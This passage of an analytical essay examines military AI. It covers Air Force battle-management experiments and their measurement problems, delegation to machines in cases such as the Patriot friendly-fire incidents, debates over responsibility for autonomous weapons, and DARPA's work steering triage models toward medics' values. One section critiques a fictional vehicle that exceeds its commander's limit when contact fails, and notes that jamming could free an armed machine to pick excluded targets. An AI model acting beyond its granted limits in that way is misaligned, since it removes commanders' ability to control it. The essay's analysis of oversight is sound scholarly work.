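| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what actions are possible and allowed against a target or other object | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Accuracy on par with people's, with one tool about 70 per cent valid |
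| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97 per cent valid, people 48 per cent |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One captain's estimate of five or six taskings in the time of one | No validity figure in the Air Force's release |

In the first experiment, described in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, and then a similar one with the new software. Because the software always came second, some of the seven-fold gain in speed may come from practice. The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the software. Still, this is one of the more useful speed figures in the series, because it measures how long people and software together took to decide.

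The speed figures for DASH 2 are harder to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a sixteen-fold difference in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Both figures describe how fast the machine produces recommendations, but a commander would want to know how long it takes until somebody has checked them and chosen one.

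The two officers also described the quality of the output differently. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised a tool's validity from 70 to more than 90 per cent. The higher figure is a prediction, since nobody ran the changed algorithm in the experiment. The general told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and a tired operator could easily miss one.

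DASH 3 produced the most striking result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports validity of 97 per cent for the best tool and 48 per cent for typical human performance. Seven teams built tools, but Henley gives no validity figures for the other six. A fair comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew.

Ohlund added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under heavy time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but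 the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative passages into a form its software could use. The reported times are for producing a plan, and nobody has published how long that preparation took. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The result is still useful because wars present officers with unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and software that retains every line of a briefing has an advantage there. The experiment suggests that a well-prepared tool can beat people working outside their specialism, but it doesn't show how the tool would compare with an experienced joint staff working on its own data.

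### Who took part and who kept score

In its releases on these four experiments, the Air Force does not state how many battle managers took part or how many plans they produced. If the 48 per cent in DASH 3 came from 25 plans, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 28 to 68 per cent. Even then, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap between that figure and the best tool's, so the sample size is a smaller problem than the unequal conditions.

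It is also unclear who decided whether a plan was valid. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans from DASH 3, but Henley names no graders and does not say whether they knew which plans came from software. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that in MASH, the operators served as the expert evaluators while the developers sat directly behind them. This arrangement is good for improving software, but evaluations by operators who had spent the fortnight helping to shape the software are a poor measure of it.

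The companies had a stake in the results because they kept the intellectual property in their tools, and the Air Force uses the findings to write requirements for future purchases. One company, Raft, has used DASH in its publicity. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* credits Raft's software with a 99 per cent success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds. The Air Force keeps the companies anonymous in its accounts of the results, so outsiders cannot match that claim to a published score.

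The organisers also had a stake in the outcome. The squadron that hosts the experiments analyses the results, and its commander said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that the purpose was to prove objectively that the process was better, without ranking the vendors. That aim may well bias the squadron's analysis towards finding an improvement.

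Measurement has since become more systematic. An official of the Air Force's research laboratory told the U.S. Air Force that in a later DASH experiment, the laboratory's software assessed each run, with and without the companies' tools, as it happened. Vendors could see the results immediately, which helps them fix faults quickly but also lets them tune a tool to score well on the measure. The final comparison would therefore need scenarios that the vendors had not seen.

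### More plans, faster plans, better plans

The experiments leave little doubt that software can produce more options than people. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The experiments also show that software is faster at narrow, well-defined tasks, although the size of the gain depends on what is timed. The evidence that software makes better plans is much weaker.

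The share of plans that are valid is a limited measure, partly because a valid plan is only one that could work, and a force can usually carry out only one plan at a time. Suppose a crew writes three plans and each has a 48 per cent chance of being valid, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.52³, or 86 per cent. If the crew can tell which one that is, its low average matters little. A more useful test would compare the plan a crew chooses with the software's help to the plan it would have chosen without it, but the Air Force has not published such a comparison.

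More options can even mislead a commander. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and a simulator estimates each plan's chance of success with a typical random error of five percentage points. On average, the top-rated plan out of three will look about 4 points better than it is, and the top-rated plan out of 300 will look about 14 points better, because a longer list contains more extreme errors. A commander who always picks the top-rated plan from a very long list is partly selecting for the simulator's errors.

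Long lists could still help by suggesting an option nobody had considered. A sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that for a reconnaissance task he automatically thought of an aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Five clearly different options would be more useful for finding such alternatives than 300 variations on an air strike, but counting solutions doesn't measure how different they are.

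### What the programmes ask for next

Armed forces are now asking for systems that link many such tools. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and MASH connected three of them using software from different companies. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that early trends again showed much faster decisions, but that the analysis was still under way. An officer on the programme told ExecutiveGov that the Air Force also wants to move the tools that pass its tests onto classified networks.

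Corbett is building AGAMOTTO because the US Army wants its next command system to include a simulation tool. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design that runs from intelligence preparation to the assessment of a finished operation. They warn that a wrong prediction of the enemy's plans can spoil the plans built on it, and that military secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature anyone's planning software is. The Chinese tender mentioned earlier asked for a model of command decisions in battalions and companies, which are much larger than the ten-soldier squad that defeated AGAMOTTO's learner.

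In its January 2026 Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management. An agent is software that carries out a task of several steps by itself. In June 2026, DARPA invited proposals for DICE, a programme on decentralised AI, in which no central system directs the rest. Both go well beyond the DASH experiments, which mostly measured one task at a time.

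Errors accumulate when tools are linked. According to Breaking Defense, producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If software performed every step with the 97 per cent validity of the best tool in DASH 3, and errors were independent and uncorrected, all 13 steps would be valid in 67 per cent of cases (0.97¹³). At 90 per cent per step, the figure would be 25 per cent. People could check the output between steps, but each check would use some of the time the software had saved.

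## What is handed over when a decision is delegated

An armed force that lets software act without checks saves time, but it also delegates the decision to the software. People can only delegate authority they have, so a captain who isn't allowed to order an air strike can't authorise a program to order one.

In a complete grant of authority, the officer defines which choices the machine may make, limits where, when and against what it may act, and keeps a way to withdraw permission. For example, an air-defence commander might let a battery fire between midnight and six at ballistic missiles heading for a particular port, but not at aircraft, and keep the ability to order it to stop sooner.

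Civilian researchers have worked out these parts in some detail for software agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers programs that use a person's online account, requires that the user can revoke the permission, that the program does only what the user could do and has authorised, and that it acts as the user's representative without becoming an account holder. If the user cannot revoke the permission, the arrangement starts to look like a transfer of the account. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds expiry times, conditions such as region, a requirement that several people agree, and a limit on how many times one agent may pass the authority to another. Armies would need that last limit if a planning agent could hand parts of its task to other agents.

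*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. This makes sense between two officers, because a superior can discipline a subordinate, but nobody can discipline a missile battery. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. A commander who delegates to a machine hands over some of the decisions and the authority to carry them out, but still has to answer for the result.

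The machine also needs a rule for cases near the edge of the grant. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope". The system acts inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside, it refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. Since a machine often can't be certain that an action is permitted, there is also a version with probabilities, in which the system may act only if

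Pr(the action is permitted, given the evidence) ≥ α(severity of the action)

The threshold α stays the same or rises as the action becomes more severe. A commander might require a probability of 0.8 before a drone moves to a new observation post and 0.999 before it fires. The weakness is that the machine estimates this probability itself, so if it is overconfident that a vehicle is a tank, it will also be overconfident that it is permitted to attack.

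### Support, fixed rules and drift

In decision support, the person still makes the choice. An engineer who programs a hatch to close above a certain pressure makes the choice in advance, and anyone who knows the pressure can work out what the hatch will do. An officer who delegates a decision knows the purpose and the limits but can't predict each choice.

The same system can be a fixed rule for one person and a delegation for another. People wrote the Patriot's firing algorithms, so its programmers could in principle trace what it will do with any radar track. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes from one Patriot accident that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. But a commander who switches on automatic mode is delegating, because the commander can't foresee how the software will classify an ambiguous track.

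Delegation can also happen unintentionally. An operator who accepts every recommendation has given up the choice, even if the system is still officially called decision support. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may then be "ornamental". This is in one way worse than delegating openly, because nobody limits where, when or against which targets the machine may use a power it officially doesn't have. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that operators have stopped making the choice, since the recommendations may simply be good. An army could test this by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its operators reject.

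### Four systems

In the 2003 Iraq war, an officer delegated the decision to fire to a Patriot missile system in automatic mode without realising it. Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars*. After a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado, units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, apparently so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Then interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer, who was at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

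The Air Force, which controls Patriot units, then barred them from firing at anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this essentially took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes the Army's later, less drastic solution, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent to each engagement.

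It is unclear whether the Tornado shootdown was also a case of delegation. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the crew followed the computer's recommendation to fire, which would be decision support. But Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If the commander sets the area, the time and the type of target, and the munition picks the particular vehicle, the commander has delegated the choice of target. If an operator picks the vehicle and the software only steers the last few hundred metres, people have delegated much less. Bode cites reports that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the final stage, which could describe either arrangement. Nalin and Tripodi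 (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, imagine a munition that is sent to destroy a radar station and attacks even though a family is driving past. The commander had authorised an attack on the radar but had set no condition about bystanders, and no one could call the munition back.

A triage assistant that ranks the wounded for a medic is decision support. It becomes a delegate if it sends the only ambulance to the first person on its list without asking the medic. DARPA's In the Moment programme has studied how willing people are to delegate in this way.

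A machine that lists targets for an officer to approve is formally decision support, even if the officer approves them in seconds. An officer who gets through 100 names in 15 minutes spends nine seconds on each, which is too little to examine the evidence. Nine seconds could be enough to confirm the targets if the officer has already studied them all week. Otherwise the machine is choosing the targets, and the officer's approval mainly determines whom an inquiry will blame.

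### The argument from speed and lost links

The usual argument for delegation is that it saves lives or wins battles, because some decisions must be made faster than people can make them, the enemy will cut the links between machines and their operators, and the machine makes no more errors than the person it replaces.

Speed is necessary in at least some fights. Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but in *Killer Robots* (2007) he expects that people will often have too little time to make the decisions on which survival depends, especially in air combat. Hawley, who distrusts the Patriot's automatic mode, accepts a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which so many ballistic missiles arrive together that they overwhelm the operators.

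Most military decisions are less urgent than this, because moving people and equipment often takes longer than deciding. Nalin and Tripodi point out that a headquarters keeps making decisions after the troops have set off, to keep its orders in line with events. But many of those later decisions also allow minutes or hours. Even in air defence, speed isn't always the difficulty. According to The Cove, the Patriot destroyed the Tornado three minutes after misclassifying it, which may have been enough time for a person to question the classification.

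The argument about lost communication links also applies to slower decisions. Human oversight depends on communications, which Sparrow calls an obvious weak point because terrain and weather can interrupt them and an enemy will try to jam or destroy them early. A force of remotely controlled machines could then stop working all at once.

But designers can have a machine respond to a lost link by turning back, waiting, or continuing only with tasks an operator has already approved, instead of making the decision itself. These options may cause the mission to fail, and a commander has to weigh that against the harm a wrong choice could do. Without the link, the commander also can't revoke the delegation. If commanders expect jamming, they have to build the revocation into the original order, for example by making the permission expire after twenty minutes.

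The claim about errors needs the most evidence. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success" despite the accidents. Of 11 engagements by American units, nine hit ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of 18 per cent, but with so few engagements the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Nobody knows how many errors crews would have made if they had made every decision themselves.

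However, the crews could have used a fact that the software did not use. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. Hawley calls the algorithms "brittle", meaning that they are unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. A machine can match people on average and still fail in cases where a person would notice something odd.

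Even if all three premises are true, they may be true of different decisions. Speed matters most in missile defence, where the crew often sits close to the weapon and jamming matters less. Lost links matter most for drones far from their operators, where there may be minutes to spare. The argument works only for decisions that are too fast or too remote for a person and that the machine also handles well. Winning also depends on what the enemy does. Sparrow argues that once one country fields weapons that need no oversight, every other country has a strong reason to follow. The advantage would then shrink, but both sides would still suffer from the machines' errors.

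### A rule for when to delegate

The parts of the argument that a commander could measure fit into a simple rule. Delegate if

machine's error rate × cost of an error < person's error rate × cost of an error + cost of delay

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100, the machine errs in 6 per cent of cases and the person in 3 per cent, and waiting for the person adds a loss of 5. The machine's expected loss is 0.06 × 100 = 6, and the person's is 0.03 × 100 + 5 = 8. The commander should delegate the decision to the machine, although it makes twice as many errors.

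Suppose that conditions are unfamiliar to the machine in 30 per cent of cases, and that it errs in 18 per cent of those. Its expected loss rises to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 18 = 9.6, so the person should decide. The same is true whenever unfamiliar cases make up more than a sixth of the total. A commander who has only the 6 per cent figure from the developer's tests could easily delegate the decision to the machine by mistake.

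The comparison assumes that the person still errs in only 3 per cent of unfamiliar cases, which is generous to the person. If the person erred in more than about 8.3 per cent of them, the machine would again be the better choice.

A commander could also delegate the familiar cases and have the machine refer the others to a person:

| Arrangement, with 30 per cent unfamiliar cases | Expected loss |
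|---|---|
| Machine decides every case | 9.6 |
| Person decides every case | 8.0 |
| Machine refers all unfamiliar cases to the person | 6.6 |
| Machine refers half of the unfamiliar cases and decides the rest | 8.1 |

Referring unfamiliar cases to a person gives the best result only if the machine can detect enough of them. With these numbers, it has to detect at least 53 per cent. Otherwise, having the person decide every case works at least as well.

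Higher stakes can favor the person. If the loss from an error is 200 instead of 100, the machine loses 12 even in familiar conditions and the person loses 11, so the person should decide. This agrees with the envelope's higher threshold for more severe actions. A larger loss from delay favors the machine. When a missile will land before anyone can respond, the loss from waiting is nearly as large as the missile's damage, and even a rather poor machine is better than none.

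A single error rate hides a trade-off that designers have to make. An air-defence system can fire at a friendly aircraft or fail to fire at a missile, and making it fire more readily reduces the second error but increases the first. Each error therefore needs its own rate and its own weight, based on how much harm it does. A single rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Fifty batteries running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same night, whereas fifty human crews will usually make different ones.

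Under the rule, it also doesn't matter who suffers the loss. A machine that killed three more civilians and saved four soldiers would pass, provided each life was given the same weight. Several moral objections to delegation start from the view that this calculation leaves something out.

### Who answers for the machine's choice

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows that they are surrendering and kills them for reasons of its own, not because of a malfunction. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources. This would be a war crime if a person did it, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

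Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be blamed when a weapon that learns from experience chooses whom to kill. Its programmers could neither predict nor control its choices, and may have warned the army about the risk. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine cannot meaningfully stand trial, because only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't bear the blame themselves. He concludes that using the weapon is unfair either to its victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to an officer blamed for something he could not control. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each killing, he argues that using such weapons is wrong.

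A lower error rate would make these cases rarer, but it wouldn't settle who is to blame when one occurs. The objection applies only to highly autonomous systems, however. Sparrow concedes that existing systems resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts the risk of a stray shell. He also thinks keeping a person in charge only partly solves the problem, because a pilot who fires at an icon that software has labelled "enemy" relies on the software's judgement.

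One common reply is that armies already know how to assign responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who answers for an autonomous weapon. Nalin and Tripodi suggest that commanders would be at fault if they had a suitable system for the mission and deliberately used another. If they used the right system and it did something unexpected, the army would treat the result like a human decision made in good faith. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance. That answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to the officer, at least if the officer is free to refuse, but it is less clear that someone can deserve blame merely by volunteering for it.

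Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They hold Joseph Kony, who armed children in Uganda, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a dangerous task to someone unfit for it is negligence, and so is giving it to an unfit machine.

Simpson and Müller base their account of responsibility for machines that are fit for use on civil engineering. A public authority sets the reliability that a bridge needs, an engineer builds to that standard, and drivers respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses, one can usually find out who failed, but if the cause is a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame. Regulators, engineers and commanders would share responsibility for a weapon in the same way. Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, because no standard short of perfection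 can rule them out.

Simpson and Müller permit this only if the weapon exposes the enemy's non-combatants to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. These conditions are stricter than the expected-loss rule, because an army could not justify extra civilian deaths by the number of its own soldiers it saved. They are also hard to verify, because an army can try to count the civilians a machine kills, but it can't observe how many would have died if soldiers had carried out the same operation.

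The Patriot case suggests that Sparrow's worry about unfairness to officers is realistic, even with a much simpler machine. A chain of command can always hold someone responsible, but that may be whoever was closest to the controls. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it found that he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the finding showed hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he had warned about the system's automatic mode in a paper eleven years earlier.

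### Respect for the people it kills

Two other objections would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. The first concerns what people owe an enemy. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow writes that someone must at least accept responsibility for the decision to kill, because otherwise people treat their enemy like vermin. He adds that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In a 2016 article, he argued further that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants, or even express disrespect. The second objection, made by others, is that a machine can't act for the right reasons, even when it attacks the right target.

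A reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. It is hard to see how a shell fired at a map reference from twenty kilometres away shows more respect than a drone that has at least examined its target. Sparrow can answer that a person decided to fire the shell, but a person also decided to launch the drone. The disagreement is therefore about how specific the human decision has to be. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both the responsibility gap and the argument about reasons, and argues that nothing is wrong in principle with fully autonomous weapons.

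The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that using them is justified if fewer people die. Simpson and Müller cite Noel Sharkey for the opposite prediction. If Arkin is right, an army that refused such machines for the sake of dignity would be accepting more deaths. Some of the dead would be civilians shot by frightened or angry soldiers, and it isn't obvious that this would show them more respect than being killed by a machine. But nobody has yet shown that Arkin's prediction holds in combat.

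### Meaningful human command

Much of the international debate has used the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues take it to mean that an operator oversees a system directly, understands enough of what it is doing, and can intervene. They object that constant supervision removes much of the benefit of autonomy and gives the enemy a communications link to attack.

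Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. They credit the term to Devitt, who used it in 2023 for instructions that a commander would write in advance, like the directives in which patients state what treatment they would accept. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command. The commander gives the machine an intent (the purpose, the general method and the desired end state) and sets limits on risk. The machine then works out how to carry out the intent and may pass parts of the task to other machines.

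Their fictional example is a driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly hidden one. The order puts concealment ahead of speed and requires the vehicle to report if a change of route will add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down on its own authority, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Later, a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives.

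Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show, but the machine also exceeded its limit and received permission only afterwards. The story ends well, and the choice might have looked worse if the soldier had died on the detour. The researchers' proposal relies on the machine understanding the commander's intent, but they admit that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of a task. They also hold the military unit as a whole accountable, so the family of someone killed would still not know which person made the decision.

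The greatest difficulty is that the vehicle gains freedom when it loses contact. An enemy who knows this can jam the link to give it that freedom. The harm is probably small if the vehicle is carrying a casualty, but an armed vehicle with the same fallback could choose targets that its commander had excluded. A commander can reduce the danger by stating in the order what happens to each limit if contact fails. For example, the limit on travel time might rise to 10 per cent while the limits on targets stay the same.

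## Decisions with no agreed right answer: DARPA's In the Moment programme

Commanders who delegate a decision to a machine want it to choose in a way they could accept. This is hard when good officers would disagree with each other. For example, a medic at an ambush may find one soldier close to death and three others with serious wounds who would probably survive with prompt care. One experienced medic will start with the dying soldier and another with the other three, and both can defend their choice. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether medics are more willing to hand such a decision to a machine that would decide as they would.

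DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) set out the plan. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, pointed out that the usual ways of evaluating AI need people to agree on the right answer. The programme took an idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the edge of an organ. Testers collect the boundaries that many radiologists draw, and call an algorithm comparable to a human if its boundary falls within their spread. Turek wanted to collect trusted people's decisions in the same way and see where a machine's decisions fall among them.

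The analogy is limited because an organ has a real edge, which a surgeon may later find and use to check the radiologists, while nobody can check priorities among the wounded in this way. A machine whose choices fall within the range of the experts' choices is typical of experts, but that doesn't make it right.

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. AI researchers usually attribute trust to technical performance, such as the error rate. Researchers in the programme instead look for human characteristics that create trust and that engineers could copy into a machine, such as tolerance of risk or respect for rules. In this programme, "alignment" therefore means only that a machine's choices resemble those of a particular person.

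DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the teams in the programme's four technical areas. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the machines. CACI runs the evaluation, and a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy, law and ethics. Turek expected the results to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a person could override.

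### The attributes

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency that makes experts choose differently in the same case. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes attributes from a person's competence and expertise, and says there is no canonical set. The main experiments used six. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, tested the first two in the table below. The other four come from a later evaluation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

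| Attribute | What a medic with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Number of lives | Treat whichever patients will bring the most survivors |
| Quality of life | Favour patients who should function well afterwards |
| Merit focus | Favour patients who are less to blame for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | Favour patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | Put the medic's own safety first when there is danger |
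| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of staying with the present ones |

Earlier studies in the programme tried other attributes, including willingness to deny care and concern for mission success. Changing the list is normal in exploratory research, but a result for one attribute is weak evidence about another. A medic may welcome a machine that shares their view on saving the most lives, but not care whether it shares their view on searching for casualties.

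Cohn and colleagues assume that an attribute is stable even when behaviour changes. A medic who wants to save the most lives may begin with the patients likeliest to survive and turn to the critical ones later, and they count both choices as expressions of the same attribute. This flexibility could make the theory hard to refute. McVay and colleagues found that participants' answers to the assessment questions predicted what they later did in a much freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated people and whom they evacuated. This gives the theory some independent support, though their slides don't give the size of those effects.

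### Turning answers into a score

The measurement starts with a scenario in which the participant plays a combat medic. At each decision point, or probe, the screen shows, for example, two casualties and five possible actions. In the early studies, experts gave every answer a value for the attribute being measured. A participant who answers a dozen probes therefore produces a dozen values, some high and some low.

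The researchers turn these values into a probability distribution with a kernel density estimate. They put a small smooth bump over each observed value and average the bumps:

f(x) = (1 ÷ nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) ÷ h)

Here n is the number of answers, xᵢ is the value of the i-th answer, K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. The resulting curve is the medic's profile, which is high at values the medic often chose and low elsewhere. A single average would not distinguish a medic who always answers near the middle from one who alternates between extremes.

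The machine answers the same probes and gets a curve of its own. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then measures how far apart the two curves are. It compares each distribution, P and Q, with M, the average of the two:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer, and a medic puts the number of lives first in 80 per cent of cases while a machine does so in 50 per cent. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2 for the medic and 0.5 and 0.5 for the machine, so M, their average, is 0.65 and 0.35. The medic's sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.078. The machine's is about 0.068. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.073 bits.

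The simplest way to turn this into an alignment score with a maximum of 1 is to subtract it from 1, which gives 0.927. That is a high score for a machine whose choices are equivalent to coin tosses. A machine with the opposite preference, 0.2 and 0.8, would still score about 0.72. Such a score is useful for ranking machines, but on its own it can easily give a false impression of agreement.

The divergence also compares only how often two deciders make each kind of choice, not in which cases they make it. Suppose a medic and a machine both put the number of lives first in eight cases out of ten. If the medic's two exceptions are the first two cases and the machine's are the last two, their distributions are identical, but they disagree in four of the ten cases.

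A profile based on few answers is unreliable. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but used far fewer because of the limits of the experiment. A medic whose true share is 0.8 will show a share of two-thirds or less about one time in five with 12 probes, and about one time in three with six. The kernel estimate smooths the gaps between answers but doesn't make up for having too few of them.

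### Steering the machine

To make a language model decide according to different values, the programme's teams mostly changed its instructions rather than retraining it. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. For each attribute, they wrote a prompt that defined it and described how a person with a high or low level of it behaves. The model received the prompt with the scenario and had to choose what to do.

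Hu and colleagues then added a voting step. To get a decision that reflects high fairness, they ran the model five times with the high-fairness prompt and five times with the low-fairness prompt, and subtracted each option's low-fairness votes from its high-fairness votes. Suppose the model picks option A twice and option B three times under the high-fairness prompt, and B all five times under the low-fairness prompt. A simple majority under the high-fairness prompt would choose B. After subtraction, A has 2 − 0 = 2 votes and B has 3 − 5 = −2, so A wins. The method picks the option that gains the most votes when the prompt changes from low to high fairness, which reduces the effect of any preference the model has under both prompts.

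The best model, with 13 billion adjustable parameters, chose the intended option in about 50 per cent of cases without steering. Prompting raised this to 80 per cent for high targets and 76 per cent for low ones, and the vote raised it to 83 and 86 per cent. Steering did not help every model. Falcon's accuracy on high targets fell from 61 per cent without steering to 47 per cent with the vote, while its accuracy on low targets rose from 39 to 49 per cent. All of these models are now very old.

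*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing such methods. In one example, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model chose to treat the thief first because of the injuries. When prompted to reward moral merit, it chose to treat the other person first and cited their "moral merit".

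On the scenarios from Hu and colleagues, four steered models made the intended choice in 66 to 75 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent without steering. The 50 per cent is largely a product of the test, because each scenario counts once with a high target and once with a low one, so a model that gives the same answer both times will usually get exactly half. Some figures also come from very few cases. Only three scenarios are about protocol, so 83 per cent on that attribute means five right out of six. Hu and colleagues made the intended answers obvious to a human reader, so the test shows that a model can follow a stated value in a clear case, which is easier than imitating a particular medic in an unclear one.

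*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead has the model rate each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the model rates "treat the victim first" 0.9 for merit and "treat the attacker first" 0.1. The formula picks the first option for a medic whose target is 0.8 and the second for one whose target is 0.3. The system can reuse the same ratings for every medic, which helps because six attributes with seven levels each allow 7⁶, or 117,649, profiles.

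Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* presents this arrangement as more transparent than letting the model choose, and an inspector can see which ratings led to a choice. But the formula can turn a mixed preference into a fixed one. If every case offered only those two ratings, the machine for the medic with a target of 0.3 would treat the attacker first every time, although the medic might not always do so.

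Parallax uses case-based reasoning, an older method. The machine searches a library of earlier triage decisions for one made about a similar patient by someone with the desired profile, then adapts it. Users can trace its advice to a precedent, but the machine has little to adapt when a casualty is unlike any in the library.

### Does a closer match bring more trust?

Cohn and colleagues began with ten people, some of them without medical training, who answered 28 probes in three scenarios. Their answers formed clusters, which suggested that people have distinct decision-making styles. A small internal test then showed that comparing single numbers was misleading, because even machines designed to match their targets perfectly scored only between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. The team therefore switched to comparing distributions.

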